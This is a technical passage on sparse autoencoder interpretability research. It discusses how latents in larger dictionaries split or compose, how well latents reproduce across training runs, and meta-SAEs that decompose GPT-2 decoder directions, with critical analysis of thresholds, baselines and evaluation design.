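where $S$ and $L$ are the latents taken from each. The bias $b$ is a weighted average of the two decoder biases, which were nearly identical anyway. Every latent keeps its own encoder weights, and no conversion is necessary because both SAEs read and write the same activation space. The procedure has five steps:

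1. For each latent of the larger dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction of the smaller one.
2. Label the latent "novel" if this maximum is below a threshold, and a "reconstruction" latent if it is above.
3. Draw a graph with the smaller dictionary's latents on one side and the larger's on the other, and connect every pair whose cosine exceeds the threshold.
4. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measure the mean squared error of its reconstructions.
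5. For each connected group in the graph, remove the smaller SAE's latents and put the larger SAE's latents in their place.

Leask and colleagues applied this to their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They trained all eight on layer 8 activations from 300 million tokens of web text, with the same sparsity penalty. They also used two dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. After exploratory analysis, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

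The clearest results come from the smallest pair of dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with every latent in the smaller one. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, which closes about half of the gap between the two SAEs' errors (2.72 and 2.22). So part of the smaller SAE's error comes from missing information, and Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

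One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary were a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.35), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and one for "protect" and "security" (0.30). On inputs where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger SAE's by 0.29.

Swaps, by contrast, almost always lowered L0, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Most single swaps into the smaller SAE raised the error. But when Leask and colleagues added the novel latents first and then swapped group after group, the error fell on average at both stages. The swaps probably lowered the error in this case because the novel latents share some direction with the old ones, which the swaps remove.

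Bussmann and Leask built "Frankenstein" SAEs by going through ever larger dictionaries and adding every latent whose cosine similarity with all those already collected was below 0.7. Without retraining the decoder, performance eventually got worse, because latents that shared directions added them to the reconstruction several times. With retraining, a collection of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the original SAE with 98,304. But L0 rose steeply, reaching 110 for a collection of 10,485 latents, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. The lower error therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary is better, since an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a higher L0 and a lower error.

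In some connected groups, one latent in the smaller dictionary is joined to several in the larger one, as feature splitting predicts. In others, a single latent in the larger dictionary has high cosine similarity with several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues interpret these larger-dictionary latents as interpolations or compositions of the smaller dictionary's latents.

### Why the threshold is near 0.7

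Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because most latents above it raised the error when added, and most below it lowered the error. A short calculation gives nearly the same value.

Take an input on which a large-dictionary latent with direction $d$ has activation $a$, and let $r$ be the part of the activation vector that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding the latent changes the squared error by

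$$\|r-a\,d\|^2-\|r\|^2 = a^2-2a\,\langle r,d\rangle .$$

The addition helps only if more than half of what it contributes was missing. Now suppose that the input really contains $a\,d$, and that the smaller SAE's latents can reproduce a share $s$ of the squared length of $d$ and do so at the best weights. Then $\langle r,d\rangle = a(1-s)$, and the change is

$$a^2(2s-1).$$

If only one small-dictionary latent overlaps with $d$, at a cosine of $c$, then $s=c^2$, and the change is zero at $c=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. The new latent mostly adds what the small dictionary was missing when $c$ is below this value, while the hybrid mostly represents the same thing twice when $c$ is above it.

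The observed counts roughly follow this rule. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the error when added alone. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised it, but 281 lowered it. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty could explain some of these exceptions, since it leaves part of a direction unreconstructed even when the smaller SAE has a latent for it. The smaller SAE's matching latent may also be inactive on some inputs.

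On Gemma, adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one changed from helpful to harmful at a cosine of around 0.4. A single latent with that cosine covers only 16% of the new direction. If an addition again makes no difference when 50% of its direction is already covered, other latents must cover the remaining 34%. This could mean that many of the larger dictionary's latents are sums of several in the smaller one, but the extra coverage could also come from many slight overlaps among 16,384 latents. The lower threshold is therefore a reason to look for composition on Gemma but does not establish it.

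### Compositions that the threshold misses

The trouble with a maximum cosine is that it measures the overlap with one latent, whereas the error depends on the share $s$ that all of them cover together. An equal sum of $k$ parts at right angles to each other has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with every part, although the parts explain it completely:

| Equal orthogonal parts | Cosine with each part | Label at 0.7 | Label at 0.4 |
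|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | reconstruction | reconstruction |
| 3 | 0.577 | novel | reconstruction |
| 4 | 0.500 | novel | reconstruction |
| 6 | 0.408 | novel | reconstruction |
| 7 | 0.378 | novel | novel |

At a cosine threshold of 0.7, a "small blue square" latent made of equal parts size, colour and form would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary had a latent for each part. If a latent instead has two equal parts that together explain a share $s$ of its direction, its cosine with each is $\sqrt{s/2}$, which exceeds 0.7 only when $s$ is above 98%. Real fits leave more than 2% unexplained, so most "blue square" latents with equal parts would also count as novel.

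Unequal weights cause the opposite mistake. A direction with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 to two orthogonal parts has a link to the first part only, so it looks like splitting. With orthogonal parts, both cosines can exceed 0.7 only if they lie between 0.700 and 0.714. Most latents with clear links to several small-dictionary latents must therefore have parents that point in similar directions. If two parents have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, for instance, their equal sum has a cosine of 0.81 with each. Such parents could be "blue" and "square" in a model where the two share a component, but they could just as well be neighbouring latents for similar contexts, with the larger dictionary's latent between them. Counting latents with several links would therefore miss most compositions and include some interpolations.

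Regression on the smaller dictionary avoids both mistakes. For each large-dictionary direction, matching pursuit finds a short non-negative sum of small-dictionary directions.

Each latent gets two numbers, the share explained by the best single part and by the best few parts together. "Small blue square" gets 33% and 100%. A near-copy of an existing latent might get 95% and 96%. A split latent like "Monday" might get 57% from the best part and only slightly more from the best few, if the smaller dictionary has nothing else that distinguishes Monday. For a truly new direction, both numbers stay near the chance baseline, which is about 5% for four parts chosen from 768 random candidates and higher when the control matches the activations' covariance.

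Many latents will fall between these types. The three nearest neighbours of "make sure" would explain $0.352^2+0.301^2+0.299^2$, or 30%, of its direction if they were orthogonal to each other, and 19% if they had a cosine of 0.3 with each other. Both figures are well above the 4% expected from three random parts, but they leave most of the direction unexplained, which is consistent with the drop in reconstruction quality on "make sure".

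The error measurements limit how many of the 657 novel latents could be hidden compositions. For a complete sum of three small-dictionary latents, $s$ is 1, and adding it should raise the error by $a^2$ unless the smaller SAE recovers less than half of its strength. Only 29 of the 657 (4%) raised the error, so it is likely that few are complete sums of latents that the smaller SAE already uses on the same inputs. Partial sums remain possible, since the error still falls when the smaller dictionary covers up to half of the new direction. The result covers only the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. A dictionary of 49,152 has far more room for combinations, and the regression has to be run separately there.

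### Agreement between training runs

A latent may be missing from a smaller dictionary because that training run didn't learn it, rather than because the dictionary is smaller. A second dictionary of the same size, trained on the same activations from different initial weights, can serve as a control. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Only 57% of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 had such a counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Run-to-run variation could therefore explain a small part of the 43% without a match, but not most of it.

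Other SAEs overlap much less between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed for the initial weights. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine seeds of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these "orphans" had clear interpretations, so a researcher could not tell from their top examples that other runs lacked them.

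An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gave 53% for the same model, layer and dictionary size. The 11-point difference suggests some caution about the exact value, but both figures are far below 94%.

Chance alignment does not explain matches with a cosine above 0.7. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. As a control, they rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps all its internal angles but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. In the original dictionaries, the activations of stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while second-best matches had almost no correlation.

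### Why 94% and 42% can both be right

Architecture is probably the largest difference. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs used an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, and in their own comparison on GPT-2 the SAEs trained with L1 had more overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this with model, layer and dictionary size held fixed. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, with a cosine of 0.7 as the criterion for a match:

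| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance of activations | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 design gives more reproducible latents but reconstructs the activations less well. For TopK, a larger $k$ also lowers agreement. In the same study, the stable share fell from 62% at $k=32$ to 50% at $k=80$. Lim and colleagues found 64% at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$, though at $k=256$ nearly four-fifths of the latents almost never activated.

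Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap as they increased the number of latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93% among five runs of an SAE with only 15 latents. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, and found that the similarity of nearest neighbours fell as either the size or $k$ increased. A comparison across sizes should therefore keep L0 roughly constant, as Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries do. Otherwise, a drop in matches could come from the change in sparsity.

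Leask and colleagues match latents whose decoder directions are close enough, so several latents can share one counterpart. Paulo and Belrose instead pair latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. They run it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

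The one-to-one requirement explains little of the gap. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share when they used each latent's nearest neighbour instead, and Gerasimov and colleagues found 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two rules matched. The encoder requirement could matter more, because two latents can have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoder directions. It can only lower the count, but neither study measures its effect separately. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports a loose count, based on the decoder alone, alongside the strict one.

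Training length doesn't explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises agreement, and they trained on eight billion tokens against Leask and colleagues' 300 million, so training length alone would predict higher agreement in Paulo and Belrose's results. Longer training also didn't remove the disagreement in Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

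Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and report that TopK SAEs can reach a score of 0.80 with suitable design choices. This score is the average similarity over matched pairs, not the share of latents that match. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of latents had no good counterpart. The 0.80 is therefore not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share of matched latents.

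### Retrained dictionaries as a control

Run-to-run variation limits what a comparison across sizes can show. If dictionaries of the same size agree on 94% of their latents between runs, a latent's absence from a smaller dictionary is probably due to size. That absence is much weaker evidence of a size effect when agreement is 42%, because more than half of a dictionary's latents would lack a counterpart even in a retrained dictionary of the same size. The same-size control must use the same architecture, L0 and matching rule as the main comparison, since each of these can change the agreement rate by many percentage points.

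The initial weights must also differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed, so agreement within that collection can't measure reproducibility. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to shared initial weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all varied the initial weights but kept the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order probably makes their runs easier to match.

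For the regression, it helps to retrain both dictionaries. Retraining the large one shows whether "blue square" reappears as its own latent, and comparing the part directions found with the original and retrained small dictionaries shows whether the same parts explain it again. If "blue" and "square" turn up both times, the decomposition doesn't depend on the candidates from a single run. It may still reflect a general bias of SAE training, since the sparsity term favours the same combinations in every run.

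Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear across training runs. This crowding predicted stability better than how often a latent was active. The researchers had expected isolated latents to be the most reproducible, because directions in a crowded region might settle differently each time. Families of split latents lie in crowded regions, so although the study didn't examine splitting, its result makes it less likely that these families are accidents of the initial weights. It doesn't show whether they are the model's own narrow features or combinations that every SAE learns.

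The reproducibility of latents also distinguishes trained models from models with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still got good interpretability scores. Stability is therefore a useful filter for choosing which decoder directions to decompose.

A latent that fails the filter may still carry real content. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents concentrate in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones occupy, and that this subspace is much the same in every run. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because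 each run divided the plane differently.

Regression can make an unstable latent look compositional. In a plane, any direction is an exact weighted sum of any two non-parallel directions if the weights can be negative. With non-negative weights, this still holds if the two directions lie on either side of it and are less than 180 degrees apart. An unstable latent can therefore have a perfect two-part fit in each retrained dictionary, with different parts each time. If the explained share stays high while the part directions change from run to run, the fit has found a shared subspace but gives no reason to prefer one run's parts over another's.

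## Training a second autoencoder on the decoder weights

Matching pursuit can only use the candidates it is given, and a smaller dictionary may lack the right parts. A meta-SAE learns the parts instead. It is an ordinary SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE rather than on a model's activations. Its latents, called meta-latents, are directions that many latents of the original SAE share, and it represents each decoder direction as a sum of a few of them.

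Bussmann, Pearce and Leask (2024) introduced the method in a blog post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Leask and colleagues then included it in their paper, with a larger evaluation. Both the post and the paper used the layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 Small, which has 49,152 latents.

### The recipe

For a decoder direction $d_i$, the meta-SAE computes

$$a_i=\mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(W^{enc}d_i+b^{enc}\big),\qquad \hat d_i=b^{dec}+\sum_{j=1}^{2304}a_{ij}\,p_j ,$$

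where the $p_j$ are the meta-latents' own decoder directions and $a_{ij}$ is the strength of meta-latent $j$ on latent $i$. Training then goes as follows:

1. Take the decoder matrix of the trained SAE. Each of its 49,152 directions, a vector of 768 numbers, is one training example.
2. Set up a new SAE with 768 inputs and 2,304 meta-latents.
3. Feed it a batch of $B$ directions and compute the activation of every meta-latent on each.
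4. Keep the $4B$ largest activations in the whole batch and set the rest to zero.
5. Reconstruct the directions, measure the squared error and update the weights.
6. After training, replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, estimated as the average of the smallest activation that survived in each batch.

Step 4 is the BatchTopK rule, which Leask and colleagues introduced to train meta-SAEs. It fixes only the average at four parts per latent, so one latent can have a single part and another six, whereas an ordinary TopK rule would give every latent exactly four. Step 6 is necessary because a latent's parts would otherwise depend on which other latents were in its batch.

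The two descriptions of the training run disagree:

| | 2024 post | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-latents | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Average active | 4 | 4 |
| Batch size | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Passes over the data | about 667 | 2,000 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 24,000 |

The paper also specifies the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The post reports 2,000 batches and the paper reports 2,000 epochs (full passes over the data), so one description may use the wrong term. The published figure for explained variance corresponds to the paper's settings, so anyone repeating the experiment should probably start from those and check that the error has stopped falling.

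Training takes little compute either way and needs no text or language model. Even 2,000 passes involve only 98 million vectors, whereas each of the GPT-2 SAEs trained on activations from 300 million tokens.

Mayne and colleagues found that steering vectors fall outside the distribution an ordinary SAE is trained on. A meta-SAE's encoder avoids this problem because it is trained on decoder directions, the same kind of vector it receives. However, it still only estimates the weight of each meta-latent in a single pass. Using non-negative least squares to refit the weights of the selected meta-latents, with the bias held fixed, can reduce the error but not increase it.

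### What the settings control

The number of meta-latents relative to latents matters most. With 49,152 meta-latents, the meta-SAE could copy every decoder direction and explain all of the variance using one meta-latent per direction, which would reveal no compositional structure. With 2,304, it has only one meta-latent for every 21 directions. If each direction uses four meta-latents, the average meta-latent is active on about 85 directions, so it has to capture something they share.

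Other studies have used larger ratios of meta-latents to latents. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE to penalise decomposable latents, using 1,800 meta-latents for 20,480 latents (8.8%). In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used one meta-latent for every four latents.

A meta-SAE that only copies individual directions can explain 4.7% of the variance at the original ratio of meta-latents to latents, 8.8% at Levinson's and 25% at one in four, so explained variance is not comparable across ratios. The Matryoshka study reports 55% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, almost exactly the figure for GPT-2, but with over five times as many meta-latents per latent.

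A low ratio leaves rare parts without a meta-latent. No study has established a best value. Levinson acknowledges setting the ratio without testing alternatives. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask chose their settings after limited experiments, judging by both reconstruction and interpretability. Interpretable examples are weaker evidence when the settings were chosen partly for interpretability. A more careful approach would be to train meta-SAEs at several ratios, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, and rely on the parts of a latent that recur at every ratio.

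Increasing the average number of active meta-latents has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because using more meta-latents improves the reconstruction of a decoder direction even when they are meaningless. Levinson's meta-SAE had an average of eight active meta-latents per decoder direction.

Hundreds of passes over the same data could make the meta-SAE overfit. Its roughly 3.5 million encoder and decoder weights are too few to memorise most of the 38 million entries in the decoder matrix it trains on, but it can memorise some. Measuring the fit on held-out latents would show how much.

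### The parts of "Einstein"

Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. The best-known decomposition is that of a latent active on references to Albert Einstein, which has six active meta-latents. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask compared them with the latents closest to "Einstein" in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. In this table, each side has its own ranking, so entries in the same row need not correspond:

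| Meta-latent | Weight | Latent in the 3,072 dictionary | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| science and scientists | 0.31 | economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
| prominent figures | 0.30 | science and scientists | 0.39 |
| cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| electricity and energy | 0.20 | astronomical terms | 0.30 |
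| words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

All six meta-latents fit Einstein in some way, though not perfectly. The physics they cover is electricity and energy, not relativity or quantum mechanics. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask point out that Einstein's own research areas are rarer concepts, and a set of 2,304 meta-latents may be too small to include them.

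The weights also show how incomplete the decomposition is. If the meta-latents' directions have length one and are at right angles, the six together explain

$$0.31^2+0.30^2+0.25^2+0.21^2+0.20^2+0.19^2=0.37,$$

or 37% of the squared length of "Einstein". If they have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the figure rises to about 55%. The six latents from the ordinary dictionary would explain about 48% under the same assumption, even though one of them (Wikileaks and Airbnb) has no obvious connection to Einstein.

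The latents nearest to Einstein in the large dictionary itself are closer than either set, but less useful as parts. They include "physics" (0.50), famous scientists and philosophers (0.49), "astronomer" (0.47) and Edison (0.47). Edison is similar to Einstein but is not a property of him, just as "blue circle" is close to "blue square" but is not part of it.

Other decompositions vary in quality. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R", and activities or processes. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last presumably because Google is based in California. A latent for democratic principles and social equality has vaguer meta-latents, such as "themes of personal development". Bussmann, Pearce and Leask call these examples "slightly cherry-picked".

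Randomly chosen latents give a better idea of a typical decomposition. One is active on "parted", as in "parted ways" or "parted company". Its meta-latents are for ending or stopping (0.35), phrases like "square off" and "iron out" (0.27), "part", "portion" and "piece" (0.27), crossings and boundaries (0.23), and collaborations (0.18). The ending meta-latent matches the word's meaning, the "portion" one matches only its form, and the crossings one probably helps to predict the next word, "ways". A decoder direction can thus combine information about a word's meaning, its spelling and what is likely to follow it.

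Another randomly chosen latent is for phrases such as "sheet of" and "wall of". Four of its five meta-latents are plausible: "of" phrases for collections, physical descriptions, "of" phrases for quantities, and phrases with "of" and "with". The fifth is for user prompts with "to". The squares of the five weights sum to 35%, but the meta-latents probably overlap and so explain more of the latent's direction than that. In the 3,072-latent dictionary, a single latent for phrases like "network of" has a cosine of 0.62 with the same direction, which explains 38% of it. One ordinary latent may therefore explain this direction nearly as well as the five meta-latents do.

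The most frequently used meta-latent has no clear meaning. It is active on 2% of the dictionary, or nearly a thousand latents, which is about twelve times the average for a meta-latent. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask suggest that it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain badly. If so, it doesn't represent a part of the latents it is active on, and a count of parts per latent should leave it out.

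### Choosing a latent from its parts

To evaluate the decompositions on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge:

1. The model reads inputs that activate a latent to different degrees and writes an explanation of the latent.
2. For each meta-latent, it reads the explanations and top examples of all the latents on which that meta-latent is active, and describes what they have in common.
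3. For a test latent, it receives the descriptions of the active meta-latents and five latent explanations, one correct and four from random latents. It chooses the explanation that fits best.

On a random sample of 1,000 latents, the judge chose correctly 73% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the sampling error is only about three percentage points, so the descriptions clearly carry information about the latents. A judge that identified 66% of the latents and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

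The task is fairly easy, though. Four random latents from a dictionary of 49,152 will rarely have anything to do with Einstein, so "German names" or "science" alone could be enough to identify the right latent. The score therefore doesn't show that the parts are complete or all correct. The task would be much harder if the wrong answers were the latent's nearest neighbours, since the judge would have to tell Einstein from Edison.

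The test is also somewhat circular, because the model writes each meta-latent's description from the latents on which it is active, including the test latent. An average description is based on 85 latents, so the test latent has little influence on it, but a rarely used meta-latent might get a description that nearly matches the test latent's own. Writing the descriptions without the test latent would fix this.

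Even a perfect score would not show that the latents are sums. Suppose a method sorted the dictionary into overlapping groups of similar latents, such as scientists, celebrities and Germans, and described each group. Its descriptions would identify Einstein just as well, whether or not his direction is a sum of the groups' directions. The test shows that related latents share meta-latents. Evidence that latents are sums has to come from how well the second autoencoder fits the decoder directions, and from interventions such as Bussmann, Pearce and Leask's attempt to change single facts about a city by swapping meta-latents.

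### Meta-latents and an ordinary small dictionary

The meta-SAE learns mostly the same individual directions as an ordinary SAE of that size, as the similar columns of the Einstein table suggest. Many meta-latents have a counterpart in the 3,072-latent dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Meta-latents are closer to orthogonal to each other than the latents of the large dictionary are, but the latents of the 3,072-latent dictionary are about as close to orthogonal as the meta-latents, so the difference comes from dictionary size.

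Some meta-latents differ in breadth from the corresponding latents in the small dictionary. For example, the small dictionary's astronomy latent is active mostly on words for the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, while the corresponding meta-latent is active on latents for galaxies, black holes, astronauts and Star Wars.

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask replaced each meta-latent's decoder direction with the closest direction from four ordinary dictionaries of 768 to 6,144 latents, then trained the encoder for another 5,000 epochs. The reconstruction was only slightly worse than the original meta-SAE's. Leask and colleagues take this as evidence that large-dictionary latents are composed of latents from smaller SAEs.

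The four dictionaries have 11,520 latents in total, however, and the experiment used the finished meta-latents to pick the best matches. It shows that the small dictionaries contain the useful directions, but not that a researcher could easily have found them without a meta-SAE. A fairer test would use matching pursuit to choose four parts per latent from one small dictionary and compare the explained shares. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask expect such sparse regression to give similar results. They recommend meta-SAEs mainly for convenience, because meta-SAEs take little compute to train at any size and give direct control over the number of parts, but someone who already has a smaller SAE may not need one.

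The meta-latents and the 3,072-latent dictionary differ more in which latents they relate to each other than in their directions. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask drew two graphs over the 49,152 latents. One graph connects two latents if they share a meta-latent. The other connects them if both have a cosine above a threshold with the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. They set the threshold so that both graphs had the same number of edges, and only 28.92% of the edges were the same.

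The two methods agree well above chance, although 71% of the edges differ. If each latent has four meta-latents, and each of those is active on 84 other latents, then each latent has edges to at most about 340 others, or 0.7% of the dictionary. Two unrelated graphs of that density would have less than 1% of their edges in common, or a little more if some meta-latents are active on many more latents than others.

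Some of that difference probably comes from how the graphs are built. Only a limited number of meta-latents can be active at once, so if "science" already explains the overlap between two latents, "physics" may stay inactive. The cosine graph has no such limit and counts both. Its fixed threshold also separates pairs that differ only slightly. If the threshold were 0.30, a pair with a cosine of 0.31 would get an edge and a pair with 0.29 would not. To tell whether the meta-SAE reveals different relationships, one would also need to measure the overlap between two meta-SAEs trained from different seeds. If that were 35%, an overlap of 29% with the small dictionary would be little evidence that the relationships differ.

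### One meta-SAE for eight dictionaries

Meta-SAEs can also help distinguish feature splitting from composition. The "Monday" example left open whether the remainder of a split latent is a direction that other latents also use. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask trained a single meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which range from 768 to 98,304 latents, so that latents from every dictionary could be decomposed into the same set of meta-latents.

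In the dictionary of 24,576, a latent for the word "talk" has only one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it splits into seven latents, of which the post lists six:

| Latent in the larger dictionary | Meta-latents besides "talking/speaking" |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion, interview |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | verbs in the imperative |
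| "let's talk about" | "let's" and "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | none |
| "talking point", "talking head" | verbs as adjectives; profane language |
| "talking", "chatting" | conversation, discussion, interview |

Most of the additions describe a grammatical role that any verb could have, such as starting a command or serving as a noun. In these cases the remainder appears to be a separate part, and the narrow latent looks like the sum of a word and a role. The exception is profane language, which has no obvious relation to talking points.

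Having only one meta-latent does not show that the broader "talk" latent is atomic. If several dictionaries have a latent for "talk" with nearly the same direction, that direction appears several times in the training data, and giving it its own meta-latent reduces the error on each copy. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask suspect that this repetition is the main reason for the pattern. They also found that latents from smaller dictionaries have fewer active meta-latents on average, which repetition would explain just as well as greater simplicity would.

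One could separate the two explanations by keeping a single copy of each group of near-duplicates before training, or by weighting each group as one example. If "talk" still had only one meta-latent, repetition would not be the reason. The eight dictionaries also contribute unequal numbers of directions, with half of the 195,840 coming from the largest dictionary and 0.4% from the smallest.

### Would an ideal dictionary decompose as well?

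A commenter on the post doubted that a successful meta-SAE shows much about whether latents are atomic. The commenter argued that even with an idealised SAE, one might be able to train a smaller meta-SAE that loses some information, if it could drop rare events or properties with little penalty. The commenter added that one could equally describe a large SAE's latents as just compositions of a smaller SAE's latents. The post's side replied that an idealised SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but that such an SAE may be neither possible nor desirable. They agreed with the comparison to smaller SAEs, and described the contribution as showing that latents can be decomposed, by whatever method.

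If the directions of an ideal dictionary were unrelated and spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the earlier estimates suggest that a meta-SAE would explain perhaps 12% of the variance, far less than the observed 55%. But real features could be atomic and still have related directions. If an ideal dictionary had few effective dimensions, a meta-SAE might explain close to 55% of its variance.

Neither Bussmann, Pearce and Leask nor Leask and colleagues report a chance baseline, which would help settle the matter. The post's substitution experiment does include a control with random meta-SAE decoder directions, but that control is applied to the real dictionary. The missing baseline would be a meta-SAE fully trained on a random dictionary.

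Later studies don't establish how much variance a meta-SAE would explain if the decoder directions had no compositional structure. In the Matryoshka study, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and 42% for an SAE trained with nested dictionaries, a design meant to keep general features separate from specific ones. This difference shows that the score depends on how the original SAE was trained, but not how much of the 42% would remain without composition. Levinson's comparison runs without the penalty show that the penalty, rather than joint training, causes the reported changes in the main SAE, but they don't provide that baseline either.

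The closest calculation is in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained SAEs on a different kind of weights, the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. The paper essentially counts how many truly Gaussian vectors an SAE could memorise, and estimates from this that the SAE could explain at most 6.35% of their variance. But its SAEs explained about the same fraction of variance in the hidden states of a trained Pythia model as in those of an untrained one. Beating a Gaussian baseline therefore isn't enough to show that a structure was learned.

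For a meta-SAE, the minimum control is to train another with the same settings on 49,152 covariance-matched random vectors. A second control could use the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with decoder directions constrained to stay within a fixed cosine of their random starting values. These SAEs matched fully trained ReLU SAEs in explained variance and lost only about 6% relative to unrestricted SAEs of the same design. Training a meta-SAE on such a dictionary would show how much composition appears in directions that reconstruct activations well but have barely moved from random positions. Until someone runs these controls, 55.47% is only an upper limit on the share that composition accounts for in this decomposition.

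### Equal weight for rare and common latents

An ordinary SAE trains on tokens, so common concepts dominate its loss, but a meta-SAE trains on decoder directions, and each direction counts once, however often its latent is active. One commenter therefore expected a meta-SAE to have coarser latents than an ordinary SAE for concepts that are common in text, and finer ones for rare concepts that still have their own latents.

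Suppose one topic appears on 5% of tokens and has 10 latents, while another appears on 0.1% of tokens and has 100. An ordinary SAE gets 50 times as many examples of the common topic, but a meta-SAE trains on one decoder direction per latent, so it gets 10 times as many examples of the rare topic and will probably give it more meta-latents. The reply to the comment called this plausible and added that meta-SAEs should also favour features that split into many latents, because a meta-latent for the shared part then helps to reconstruct all of them. Nobody had checked either prediction at the time.

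The commenter's remedy was to sample each direction in proportion to its latent's average activation over the token data. Equal weighting is reasonable for describing the contents of a dictionary, while weighting by activation gives parts that matter more for typical text. With equal weighting, it makes sense to first remove latents that are almost never active. Their directions may still be close to their random starting points, and they add noise to the training data and lower the explained variance.

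### Meta-latents can be composites too

The method does not ensure that meta-latents are atomic. Training favors combinations in a meta-SAE just as it does in any TopK SAE, so a meta-SAE might learn a single "famous scientist" meta-latent instead of "famous" and "scientist". Bussmann, Pearce and Leask acknowledge that meta-SAEs may learn "common compositions of these compositions", and say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size.

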